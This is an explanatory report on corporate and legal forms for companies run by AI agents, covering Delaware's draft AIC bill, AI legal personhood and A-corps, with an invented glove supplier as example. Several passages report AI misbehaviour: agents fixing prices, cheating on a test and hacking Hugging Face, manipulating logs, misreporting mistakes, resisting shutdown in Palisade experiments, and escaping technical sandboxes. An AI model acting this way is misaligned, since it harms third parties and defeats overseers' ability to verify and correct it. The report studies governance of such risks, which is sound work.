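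Brensing chose EU jurisdictions such as Cyprus and Malta, which allow one company to be a director of another. The design would need changes elsewhere. A UK operating company would need a human director alongside the corporate one. In Delaware, a holding company cannot sit on the board of an operating corporation, but it could manage an operating LLC. The three directors would then form the holding corporation's board, and the agents would run the LLC.

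Brensing argues that this structure gives an injured person a clear first target, the operating company, instead of a confusing chain of developers and users. This answers the possible objection that the structure only moves responsibility from one company to another. If someone used it to evade legal obligations, a court could pierce the corporate veil and hold the owner liable.

Brensing describes the holding company as bearing ultimate liability, but under ordinary company law a parent company is normally just a shareholder and does not owe its subsidiary's debts. To hold the parent liable, an injured person would have to persuade a court to make an exception, known as veil piercing. Suppose the invented company kept $1.5 million of its $2 million in net assets in a holding corporation and left $0.5 million in an operating LLC. Someone with a valid claim for $2 million could normally collect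 the LLC's $0.5 million and, if the policy covered the loss, the $1 million of insurance. Even with the insurance, $0.5 million would go unpaid, whereas a single corporation could have paid in full.

A founder who wants the holding company to take responsibility for the agents should therefore have it sign a guarantee. Without one, the structure mainly protects the owner. Brensing's test of the design, a pair of companies in Cyprus, is still in development and has produced no results yet.

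### Comparing the forms

Under every form, it is uncertain whether a deal that an AI agent makes without human approval binds the company. The table therefore lists the people and bodies that can clearly bind it, and the questions specific to each form.

| Form | Humans required | Who can bind the company | Who is exposed to loss | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation with a board | At least one director | The board, and officers within their authority | Shareholders, up to what they invested | How much daily business a board may leave to agents |
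| Delaware corporation without a board | None, on LoPucki's reading | The person or company that the certificate names | Shareholders, if there are any | Whether a court would accept a software-run LLC in place of the board |
| UK private company | At least one director | The directors and people they authorise | Shareholders, up to what they invested | Whether a single human director may leave the business to agents |
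| German GmbH | At least one managing director | The managing directors | Shareholders, who may also owe the company for letting a barred person run it | Whether that extra liability covers handing the business to software |
| LLC with members | None directly, since a member can be a company | Members or managers, as the agreement provides | Members, up to what they invested | Whether the agreement can leave every decision to software |
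| LLC without members | None, on Bayern's reading | Nobody clearly, apart from a lawyer or other person hired in advance | Creditors and injured people, since no owner has money at stake | Whether the LLC survives once its last member leaves |
| Holding and operating company | One person controlling the holding company, plus any the local law requires | The holding company, acting as director or manager | The holding company, up to what it put in, unless it gives a guarantee | Whether a court would make the holding company pay more |

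The invented company is a corporation because that form gives it human decision-makers without special drafting. Its certificate keeps the standard rule on boards, so the Delaware Code sets out who holds power, how they vote and how shareholders can replace them. A supplier or a court can look up those rules, whereas an LLC's operating agreement is usually private. The company also does not risk $2.5 million in assets on Bayern's fourth step.

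A corporation requires paperwork for annual shareholder meetings, elections and minutes, though agents can prepare most of it. A founder who prefers an LLC could get much of the same protection by requiring three human managers in the operating agreement and making that clause very hard to amend.

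## Delaware's proposed company managed by an AI agent

Legislators wrote the rules for corporations and LLCs with human managers in mind. Delaware is considering a form for companies managed by AI, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). It would have one owner, called the member, and an AI agent would manage it in place of a board. Nobody can form an AIC yet, because no legislator has introduced the bill. The draft is still useful to a founder because it answers questions that existing law leaves open, such as whether an agent's purchase binds the company.

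The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, would create the AIC in one half and set up a "regulatory sandbox" in the other. The sandbox is a supervised trial in which selected businesses operate under special rules for a limited time. AICs could operate only inside the sandbox while the trial lasts.

### How the company would work

The member chooses the AI agent that manages the company and can replace that agent. Section 81-301 makes this manager "an agent of the AIC", meaning its legal agent. Under existing law, software cannot be a legal agent, so it is unclear whether the invented company owes the glove supplier any money. An AIC would owe the price, as long as the purchase was within the agent's authority.

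Under the draft, the AIC, not the agent, would own the assets, and only the member could start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. If the glove supplier cheated the company, the agent could prepare the case, but the member would have to decide whether to sue. WHYY News' *‘Not putting brakes on’* differs from the draft in describing the agent as able to own assets and file lawsuits.

The manager must document every action it takes in a signed record, and an electronic signature is enough. The draft assumes a single managing agent, so it is unclear whether other agents working under it would have to sign too. If they did, the invented company would produce 4,000 signed records each working day, or about two million over a two-year test. The member could read any of them and would have to keep them for at least two years after the test.

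An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. Its founding certificate would have to describe the business in reasonable detail, because the member can become liable for business outside that description. "Selling laboratory supplies wholesale" would cover the gloves but might not cover sales of data about what universities buy, if the agent began selling it.

The operating agreement must also summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The member can upgrade the agent freely as long as the summary stays correct. An agent like Skyfall AI's Steve, which rewrites parts of its own code, could make the summary wrong without any human deciding to change the agent.

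If an AIC loses its manager, the member must appoint another AI agent within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. Three part-time directors could hardly do the agents' work, so they would probably have to stop accepting orders.

### Getting into the sandbox

A committee with ten voting members would decide who may take part. They are the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission, two lawyers and two AI specialists chosen by the governor, and two people chosen by the Secretary of State. Approval would take six votes. The Secretary of State would have a lot of influence for one official, chairing the committee, reviewing applications before it votes, and setting the minimum capital for AICs.

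An applicant would have to describe its test, the risks to other people and how it would shut the agent down. It could also ask for exemptions from specific state rules, although the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, could not predict which exemptions applicants would want and told the news site Spotlight Delaware that the state would find out when people applied. Criminal law and consumer protection law would continue to apply in full. The committee would normally decide within 30 to 60 days, and a rejected applicant could not appeal.

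Each test may last up to 24 months. The sandbox closes 30 months after the state puts it into operation, and the Act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless the legislature extends it. The committee's final report is due within six months after the last test ends, so it could arrive after the Act has expired, and interim reports are optional. Legislators might therefore have to decide whether to keep the AIC before seeing the full results.

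The public would see even less, because the draft exempts many records submitted to regulators from the state's freedom of information law (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Callahan had earlier promised a trial that involved the public "from the start", according to Government Technology.

During a test, an AIC may trade only with organisations, so it could sell gloves to the university but not to a student. A shop like Andon Market could not take part because it sells to the public. Before dealing with a supplier or customer, the AIC must disclose who owns it, that its owner has a liability shield, when the test ends and where to complain. It must also make clear that Delaware does not endorse the product.

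The list of disclosures does not expressly include the fact that an AI agent runs the company. The company's name must contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, but a supplier might not know what "AIC" stands for. The student who burns her hand would receive no disclosure, because she never dealt with the company.

### A human board above the AIC

During the trial, an AIC's member could only be an organisation, although news reports often describe it as a person or an organisation. An approved applicant must be the AIC's sole member, section 8005 limits applications to entities formed under Delaware law, and section 8001 excludes individuals from the definition of "entity". The chapter on AICs allows an individual to be a member, but it is subject to the sandbox rules, so this permission would matter only if Delaware kept the AIC after the trial.

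A corporation with three human directors would therefore qualify. The invented company could apply, form an AIC and transfer its business to the new company. Its directors would stay at the parent company and choose the agent, supply the capital, decide on lawsuits and close the AIC if necessary. This arrangement would closely resemble Brensing's pair of companies, except that the law would recognise the AI agent as the subsidiary's manager.

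The parent would owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, which is more than most company owners owe, but these duties may be hard to enforce. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so a parent that neglected the AIC would have to sue itself. A receiver, whom a court appoints to take over a company's affairs, might find a way to enforce the duties, but the draft does not specify one.

The draft doesn't require the parent to have a human board. The parent could be an LLC, which on Bayern's reading might have no human owners or managers. The draft blocks the simplest version of this arrangement, because an AIC cannot own another AIC and an AIC without a member dissolves. Applicants must also name a human contact. Otherwise, the committee would have to notice that no human controlled the parent.

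### Presumed knowledge and intent

Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or intended. For example, a person who repeats a false statement commits fraud only if she knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. Such a test is hard to apply to software, so section 81-103 of the Delaware General Assembly draft provides a starting point.

First, it presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. Suppose the glove supplier's data sheet shows that the gloves resist acid for only ten minutes. The AIC is presumed to know this if the agent has the sheet, or if the agent could have worked it out from chemistry in its training data, even if it never did. The law does not usually treat a human buyer as knowing everything she could have worked out.

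Second, section 81-103 presumes that the agent intended its own acts and any consequences that an ordinarily careful person could have foreseen. Such a person could foresee that weak gloves would lead to burns. A court would therefore start by presuming that the agent intended to burn the student, although it would be more natural to say that the agent bought the wrong gloves by mistake.

A defendant can normally rebut a presumption with evidence, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Fasken also considers it unclear how the presumptions would work in practice. The agent's own account of its reasoning would be a poor defence because models still misreport their own mistakes.

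The presumption about intent covers the agent but does not mention the AIC, so a claimant would need ordinary rules to attribute the agent's intent to the AIC. Neither presumption applies to the member, so the parent's directors could still argue that they knew nothing about the gloves.

### When the member pays

The bill's principal drafter, corporate lawyer Zeberkiewicz, compared the AIC's liability shield to that of any limited liability company when he spoke to Spotlight Delaware. The AIC's shield would be stronger in one respect. An injured person can sometimes make an ordinary parent company pay by proving that its subsidiary was a mere instrument or acted as its legal agent. Neither argument would succeed against an AIC's member if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it acted.

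The member would lose its protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if it let the AIC do business that it knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. The definition of "willful" is broad and covers a violator who should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. What counts as "using" the AIC is less clear. If an agent fixed prices with a rival, as agents did in Andon Labs' simulation, a parent that didn't know could argue that it had not used the AIC to break the law.

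To be adequately capitalised, an AIC must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for its kind of business and pay its debts on time. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or cash equivalents. The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set the minimum.

Suppose the minimum is $500,000 and the invented company is an AIC with a parent corporation. It has its usual $2.5 million in assets, including enough cash, and $0.5 million in liabilities. A court then orders it to pay $5 million for injuries from defective gloves.

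| | When the agent buys the gloves | After the judgment | After the judgment, if the insurer pays $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Liabilities | $0.5 million | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Liabilities plus the minimum | $1 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Surplus or shortfall | $1.5 million surplus | $3.5 million shortfall | $2.5 million shortfall |

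Section 81-303(c) tests the AIC's capital at the time of the act. The AIC had $1.5 million more than it needed when the AI agent bought the gloves, so the injured people could not hold the parent liable by arguing that the AIC was the parent's instrument or legal agent.

Other sections seem to give them another way to collect. Section 81-402(b) requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under section 81-403, the member owes that money to the AIC, and the AIC's creditors can enforce the debt. After the judgment, the parent would have to add about $3.5 million, or $2.5 million if the insurer paid, which would be enough to pay the judgment in full. The shareholders of an ordinary corporation would owe nothing in the same position.

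The parent can reasonably point to section 81-303(a), which frees the member from the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" if the only ground for liability is that it is the member. If the parent had to contribute money after every large judgment, the section would protect it from very little. The draft also lets a court dissolve an AIC that is short of capital, which suggests that the drafters did not expect the member to make up every shortfall.

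The creditors can answer that the parent would be paying under a separate duty, and that the capital test expressly counts liabilities, including contingent ones. Their reading seems slightly stronger on the wording alone, but it fits badly with Zeberkiewicz's stated aim of protecting owners. No court has considered the question, and the legislature could settle it by adding a sentence.

The capital test could also matter before a court rules on a claim. A pending lawsuit is a contingent liability, and the draft doesn't explain how to value one. If an accountant gave the claimants a 20% chance of winning and counted the $5 million claim as $1 million, the AIC would still pass the test. At 30%, the claim would count as $1.5 million, which would use up the whole surplus, and the parent would have to start adding money.

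Even on the creditors' reading, the right to demand more capital is worth only what the parent can pay. A parent that had moved its whole business into the AIC would own little else. It would have to prove that it was adequately capitalised when it applied, but would not have to keep money in reserve afterwards. It could also dissolve the AIC as soon as it heard about an injury, and the draft does not make clear whether the duty to add capital would survive the dissolution.

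A parent could also take money out beforehand. Either the member or the AI agent can decide to pay the AIC's spare money to the member, as long as the AIC still meets the capital test afterwards. An AIC with a $1.5 million surplus could pay out most of it the week before an accident, if what remained was enough for its kind of business. The committee could guard against this by making approval conditional on a guarantee from the parent or on adequate insurance.

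### Norm Ai and the missing safeguards

In July 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) announced a "public-private partnership led by Norm Ai" to develop the framework for companies that want to use AICs. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds law and regulation into AI systems. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan was written by the official who would run the trial and the founder of a firm building it.

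It is unclear how much Norm Ai contributed to the bill itself. The state paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September, three months after the date on the draft, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Nay does not sit on the subcommittee that worked on the bill. State Representative Krista Griffith, who does, describes its work as separate from the Secretary of State's. However, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that the subcommittee would refine ideas from a group that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed, so the two efforts were at least connected. Patibanda-Sanchez's department declined to tell WHYY News whether the state had any written agreement with Norm Ai.

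Some descriptions of the bill include safeguards that its June text does not contain, possibly because of Norm Ai's influence. On November 30, Fasken described limits coded into each agent before it starts work and a check of every planned action against those limits. Griffith told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the agent's logs.

*Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by The Innovation Attorney, does describe all three in its account of Norm Ai's own compliance system. Staff code a company's limits into the agent, a second AI system checks each action as it happens, and attorneys review important transactions. The Innovation Attorney also writes that an agent's contract would bind the AIC only if the compliance system could prove that the agent had authority. The June text does not include that condition either.

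Commentators may have confused the product with the bill, or officials may intend to add the safeguards later. No newer draft appears to be public, and Quinn was still linking to the June text on November 19. The committee could require such checks through its own rules, without any change to the bill. They would be useful because a signed record shows what an agent did only after it has acted. However, requiring them would also create customers for Norm Ai, so the committee would need to let applicants use other suppliers.

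### Is a new form needed?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them, and that a ban would fail. In their view, a legal form would make each system's conduct traceable and give injured people a company to sue. If the United States doesn't offer one, they expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They also note that the corporation was controversial before it became ordinary.

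Callahan made a similar case to the subcommittee in June. He said that Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, already gives AI agents access to share-trading platforms, and argued that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong. Spotlight Delaware, which reported his remarks, also covered a financial reason for the proposal. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez hopes a new type of company would add to that. The annual tax on an AIC would be $1,000, so it would take at least 20,000 of them to raise that income by 1%.

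The law professor David Hoffman called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". The invented company supports the first point, because injured people can already sue it and a court can question its directors. The AIC would add certainty about contracts, the presumptions about knowledge and a better record. Delaware could give ordinary companies all three without giving their owners a stronger liability shield.

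The offshore argument is also weaker than it appears, because a business that wants to escape the courts is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The sandbox would probably attract firms that already intend to obey the law, so it would be useful for learning about cautious operators but not reckless ones.

TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects the proposal to create an "overly generous liability shield". He may be right, but that depends on how a court would read the duty to add capital. If creditors can enforce that duty after a judgment, a wealthy parent would be worse off with an AIC than with an ordinary LLC. State Representative Frank Burns thinks the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. Patibanda-Sanchez answers that the state is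 trying to define where liability falls, not to remove it.

The law professor Christopher Bruner is more concerned about which businesses Delaware would admit. He told WHYY News that there was no overall plan for dealing with harm that AI-run companies might cause. Asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded the point but said he did not believe any company would do that. The draft law itself rules out only banking. It leaves cases like the nuclear plant to the committee, which could turn them down.

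A series of security incidents has made some legislators more cautious. In July, a swarm of AI agents hacked the start-up Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Burns points out that most of the drafting was done before such incidents became public. State Senator Stephanie Hansen had praised the sandbox for putting Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News, but by September she told WHYY News that the incidents gave her pause.

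Callahan replies that the agents escaped from technical sandboxes (sealed computing environments), whereas Delaware is proposing a set of legal rules. The distinction is correct, but the legal rules still rely on records that the agent produces. Fasken cites reports that agents manipulated logs and asks how anyone could verify compliance if an agent can alter the evidence. Norm Ai's executives concede in background material that agents' behaviour "may not be fully predictable" in all situations.

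Governor Matt Meyer has rejected calls to slow down, arguing that the technology is coming anyway and that the trial would keep some human control over it. Griffith emphasises that the bill sets up a controlled trial and not a permanent change to Delaware law. This is the best argument for the bill, because a trial with few participants and a fixed end limits the damage from a mistake. The argument would be stronger if the draft capped the number of AICs or required the results to be published before the Act expired.

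### Congress and the January session

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Meyer about the plan on October 26, 2026, according to RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?*. He was concerned that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also raised the possibility that hidden interests were using state rules to shut out competitors.

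Comer asked for documents and communications going back to January 1, 2025, including conversations with consultants and "internal AI chat logs". WHYY News' *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reported a deadline of November 9. Meyer said the letter arrived five days before an election and told Delaware Public Media that the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Delaware does not appear to have published a reply.

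Comer will lose the chair in January because Democrats won the House in November. His successor could drop the inquiry, but the new majority has promised more oversight of AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Burns sees a larger risk for Delaware, that Congress might take over corporate law from the states. One letter falls far short of that, but it gives Delaware's legislators a reason to be careful with a bill that benefits only a few companies at first.

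The draft names the 153rd General Assembly, whose session ended on July 1, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026). WHYY News' *‘Unnecessary hoops’*, which covers a different proposal, explains that a new two-year assembly begins in January and that unfinished bills from the old one expire. A sponsor will have to introduce the AIC bill in the new assembly. In late October the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature, so it may not be ready when the session opens.

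Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house (25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators). If it passed and Meyer signed it in June 2027, the state could take until December to open the sandbox. The first AIC might then start trading in early 2028, and the Act would expire in June 2030.

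## Whether the AI itself should be a legal person

An AIC would be a legal person, but the AI agent managing it would not. Some scholars have considered making the agent a legal person too, with its own property and debts. The invented company's customers would gain very little from this. The case for making an agent a legal person is stronger when nobody can find its owner.

### A bundle of rights and duties

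The legal theorist Visa Kurki, as Brensing explains, describes legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights, duties and powers rather than a single status that something either has or lacks. A legislature can grant some of these and withhold others. Corporations, for example, can own land and make contracts but cannot vote.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and three colleagues, takes the same approach. It compares personhood to property, which is a bundle of separate rights, so someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. What belongs in the bundle depends on the problem a society wants to solve. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to improve how people look after it, without claiming that the river is conscious.

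Brensing also separates what we owe to an AI system from how we assign responsibility for what it does. Companies can make contracts despite having no feelings, for example, and animals may deserve moral consideration even though they can't make contracts. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, finds no evidence that any AI system is conscious, and so sees no case yet for giving one rights for its own sake. The remaining question is a practical one, whether legal personhood would help the people an AI agent harms.

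Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that if people could sue AI agents, the law would have to require the agents to hold, in their own names, assets that a court could seize to pay damages.

The agent would also need a lasting identity. Otherwise, it could evade its debts more easily than a human could, by copying itself and trading under new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name.

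Finally, a penalty would deter the agent only if it took away something the agent needs, such as money, computing power or permission to trade. Penalties can also take a faulty agent out of service or correct its behaviour, but the directors can already do both without making the agent a legal person.

The invented company's agents have none of these things. They own nothing, a copy could replace any of them overnight, and the company pays for the computing power they run on. A law that only declared them persons would not change this.

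### The EU's "electronic persons"

In a 1992 article, Lawrence Solum argued that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might deserve legal recognition. Brensing credits the article with making this a legitimate question, but it appeared long before modern machine learning and gave little practical guidance.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a "specific legal status for robots", under which the most advanced ones could become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The request did not change the law. Chesterman groups it with Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a humanoid robot the same year and calls such gestures publicity stunts. That seems unfair to the Parliament, which was trying to settle who should pay for damage caused by robots.

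A basic flaw in making an AI a legal person is that the manufacturer of a driverless car could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car. Chesterman, citing a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, calls this an empty formality if the car owns nothing.

The EU soon moved away from the idea of electronic persons. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a 2019 policy document recommended placing liability on existing people and companies, and warned against giving AI a separate legal personality. The EU's 2024 AI Act treats AI systems as tools under human control.

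### Suing a ship

Leibo and colleagues propose maritime law as a better model. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in a distant country, so the law lets injured people sue the ship itself. If the owner does not come forward, a court can seize the ship or its cargo and sell it to pay their claims.

An agent that outlives its owner and pays for its own servers poses a similar problem. Leibo and colleagues argue that requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor would not be enough, because a sponsor may disappear or may deny liability by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. A legislature could address such denials without AI personhood by making sponsors pay whether or not they foresaw the harm, but a missing sponsor is harder to deal with.

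Seizing software would achieve less than seizing a ship, because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest that courts could seize an agent's registration, which would represent its right to do business. Companies that supply AI models would refuse to serve an agent without one. The registration would have value only if nearly everyone enforced this rule.

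They also suggest that the law could require agents to hold capital or insurance, following a Roman practice called the *peculium*. A slave owner could give a slave a fund to trade with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Chesterman thinks the law of slavery is a poor foundation for the argument. The *peculium* also protected the owner, so a modern version could leave injured people worse off if it capped what the company owed.

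### An excuse for the humans

Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. The main worry is that people would use AI personhood to escape responsibility. A court can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to the people in it, but developers could build an AI person to act on its own and then deny that they control it. *Operational Agency* proposes an evidentiary framework for tracing liability to the people whose choices the system carries out.

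Supporters can reply that a legislature could add the agent as a defendant without excusing anyone else. That answers most of the objection, as long as everyone else explicitly remains liable under the law.

It is less certain that an AI's bundle of legal rights and duties would stay small. As *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) recounts, the US Supreme Court affirmed in 2010 that corporations have freedom of speech, and ruled in 2014 that privately held ones may also exercise religion. An AI agent made a legal person only so that it could pay damages might later claim rights too, perhaps including a right not to be switched off.

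### Which AI did it?

Before a court can hold an agent responsible, it must know which agent acted. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody recognises the version of the agent recorded in the logs, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

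The story raises two separate problems. Investigators need to find the human behind the act, and they may also need to identify the responsible AI as a lasting unit with stable goals. Arbel and colleagues call the first a problem of "thin" identity and the second a problem of "thick" identity.

Thin identity would be enough if humans could control everything their agents did. Arbel and colleagues think humans can't, and compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. It may be right to make Walmart pay, but the employee could most easily have prevented the killings, so the law needs to deter the employee too.

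Deterrence works only if the penalty reaches the right target. If Anna always gets the blame and her twin Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as either one succeeds, the law has to punish both. The law must therefore draw the boundaries between defendants according to their goals.

Those boundaries are hard to draw around software. In the glove order, one copy of a model might have collected the quotes and another negotiated the price. The provider might update the model a week later, and the company might change the model's instructions. A penalty on the first copy would influence the others only if they pursued the same goals, and nobody can read a model's goals directly from its code.

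In an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and they did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models take their copies into account, but one experiment on shutdown is weak evidence for deciding whom to sue.

### How an A-corp would work

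The A-corp, the human-owned and AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose, avoids having to count the agents. The company is the legal person, and the law ignores the individual agents inside it. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. The human owners register the company and disclose who they are. A change of ownership takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. They give a managing AI agent a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures other people can check but not forge.
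3. The managing agent issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. One token might let an agent read quotes, and another might let it spend up to $100.
4. A public registry lists the company's keys and can also list the limits on each agent's authority. A supplier's software checks the signature and the limits before it accepts an order.
5. A signed act counts as the company's act. The company cannot argue later that a subordinate agent exceeded its instructions.

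An agent with a $5,000 limit would sign the $3,600 glove order. The supplier would know at once that the order bound the company, and an investigator could trace the token back to the managing agent and the owners. Websites already prove their identity in a similar way, so the technology is not the obstacle.

For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives and competition. A managing agent that depends on the company's money has a reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals. If it chooses badly, those agents will waste the company's assets and the company will go bankrupt. The companies that survive should behave more and more like single agents with consistent goals, so the threat of damages can influence them.

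The owners would have limited liability, though Arbel and colleagues would accept a stricter rule if experience showed it was needed. They also think registration must eventually become compulsory, because a pedestrian has no chance to check the credentials of an AI-driven car that hits her, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. AI agents would therefore have to present credentials for significant transactions, and businesses would have to check them. A business that failed to check might share the liability.

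### Where the A-corp could fail

A valid signature shows which key approved a deal, but not whether the decision was sensible. If a customer tricked the managing agent into giving away the company's goods, as reporters did with an agent running a vending machine, the signatures would still be valid. The company would bear the loss, which is probably fair to outsiders but does not make the agent harder to fool.

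A more serious problem is harm that an agent can cause without signing anything. Under the proposal, an act without the company's certificate does not legally count as the company's. An agent breaking into a network has no reason to present a certificate, so the company could deny responsibility for the kind of harm in the FBI story. Compulsory registration would help with purchases and contracts, but much less with break-ins.

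The incentives may also be weaker than Arbel and colleagues expect, because the company's money ultimately belongs to its human owners, who can pay it out as dividends or close the business. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that owners might let a successful agent spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary, but the invented company's directors would struggle to explain such a payment to shareholders.

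Competition removes badly run companies only after they fail. Some would leave injured people unpaid, and limited liability would protect the owners from those debts. A minimum level of insurance would reduce these losses whether or not the company had a "thick" identity.

Another worry is that an agent might behave well only until it has enough resources to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents will seek resources anyway, and that a court can see and confiscate what a registered company owns. This is persuasive as long as courts can enforce their orders, but the threat of confiscation offers little protection against an agent powerful enough to ignore them. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps would not solve that problem alone.

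Much of the benefit of making an AI a legal person is available without doing so. Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company, and checking their authority as they act. The invented company could adopt part of this now by giving each agent its own key and spending limit and telling suppliers how to check them.

### Laws against AI personhood

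Several US states have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, so they would rule out personhood for a river, which New Zealand has granted. They don't prevent AI agents from running a company, because a corporation is a legal person even if AI runs it.

An Ohio bill would prohibit AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, and would make their users liable, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI broadly, to include software that can simulate humanlike functions such as learning or problem solving. The sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants courts to blame the human and not "some machine that somebody hid behind", News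 From The States reported.

The bill had not left committee by April 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469*. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends. If it became law, the invented company could keep its human directors and officers and let agents do the daily work, but an AIC or A-corp trading in Ohio might face a dispute over whether the state would recognise its AI manager.

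### What a customer would gain

Suppose the gloves injure several students at the university, whose valid claims total $600,000. The table compares what they could collect if the law let them sue the corporation, the agent or both. In the last two rows, the law requires the company to provide the agent with a $200,000 fund.

| Defendant | Money available | Amount the students collect |
|---|---|---|
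| The corporation | $2 million in net assets, plus up to $1 million of insurance | $600,000 |
| An agent that owns nothing | None | Nothing |
| An agent with a fund | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The corporation and the agent with a fund | $2 million in total, plus up to $1 million of insurance | $600,000 |

Replacing the corporation with the agent would cost the students at least $400,000. Adding the agent as a second defendant would gain them nothing, because the fund would consist of money the company already had. The fund might help if the company went bankrupt and the law reserved that money for injured people ahead of other creditors. A trust account could do the same without making the agent a legal person.

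The students would also find it harder to learn what went wrong. They would have to work out which of several agents to sue, and the company might already have replaced that one. A court can question a director under oath and punish her for lying, but it has no similar way to make an agent tell the truth.

In the Air Canada case, the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity, as Desai and Riedl describe. The customer could sue a solvent company and had no reason to sue the chatbot instead.

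The students would have a reason to sue the agents if the company dissolved, its directors disappeared and the agents kept trading with money that only the agents controlled. The directors can guard against this by keeping every account in the company's name and making sure a human can always freeze it.

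## Appointing three directors and deciding what they keep for themselves

Because AI agents cannot be held responsible for a company, its founder has to appoint directors who can, and settle which decisions the directors will make themselves. Three is a sensible number for a small company, although the evidence comes from companies with human managers. The directors can leave routine trade to the agents, but they should keep decisions that could seriously damage the company, along with any change to the agents' model, goals or permissions.

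### Research on board size

In *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, Yermack (1996) compared 452 large US industrial corporations between 1984 and 1991. Companies with smaller boards tended to have a higher Tobin's Q (roughly, market value divided by the cost of replacing the company's assets), even after Yermack allowed for differences in size, industry and growth opportunities. However, nearly all of these boards had between 6 and 24 members, so the study provides little evidence on whether three directors are better than five.

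Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998), in *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms*, studied companies much more like the invented one. Their sample contained 879 Finnish companies, including 182 wholesalers, and the median company had three directors and assets of about $800,000. Most had no share price, so the researchers compared each company's return on assets with its industry median. Profitability fell as boards grew from two members to six, even after controlling for company size, age and growth.

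Eisenberg and colleagues followed 423 of the companies over two years to check whether struggling companies had added directors to get help, which would also link larger boards to lower profits. Companies with poor results replaced more of their directors but did not end up with larger boards. Growing companies may also give a seat to their bank, whose representative then argues against risky projects. The banker's caution would then explain the lower profits better than the number of seats. The study left out companies with a single director, so it can't show whether three are better than one.

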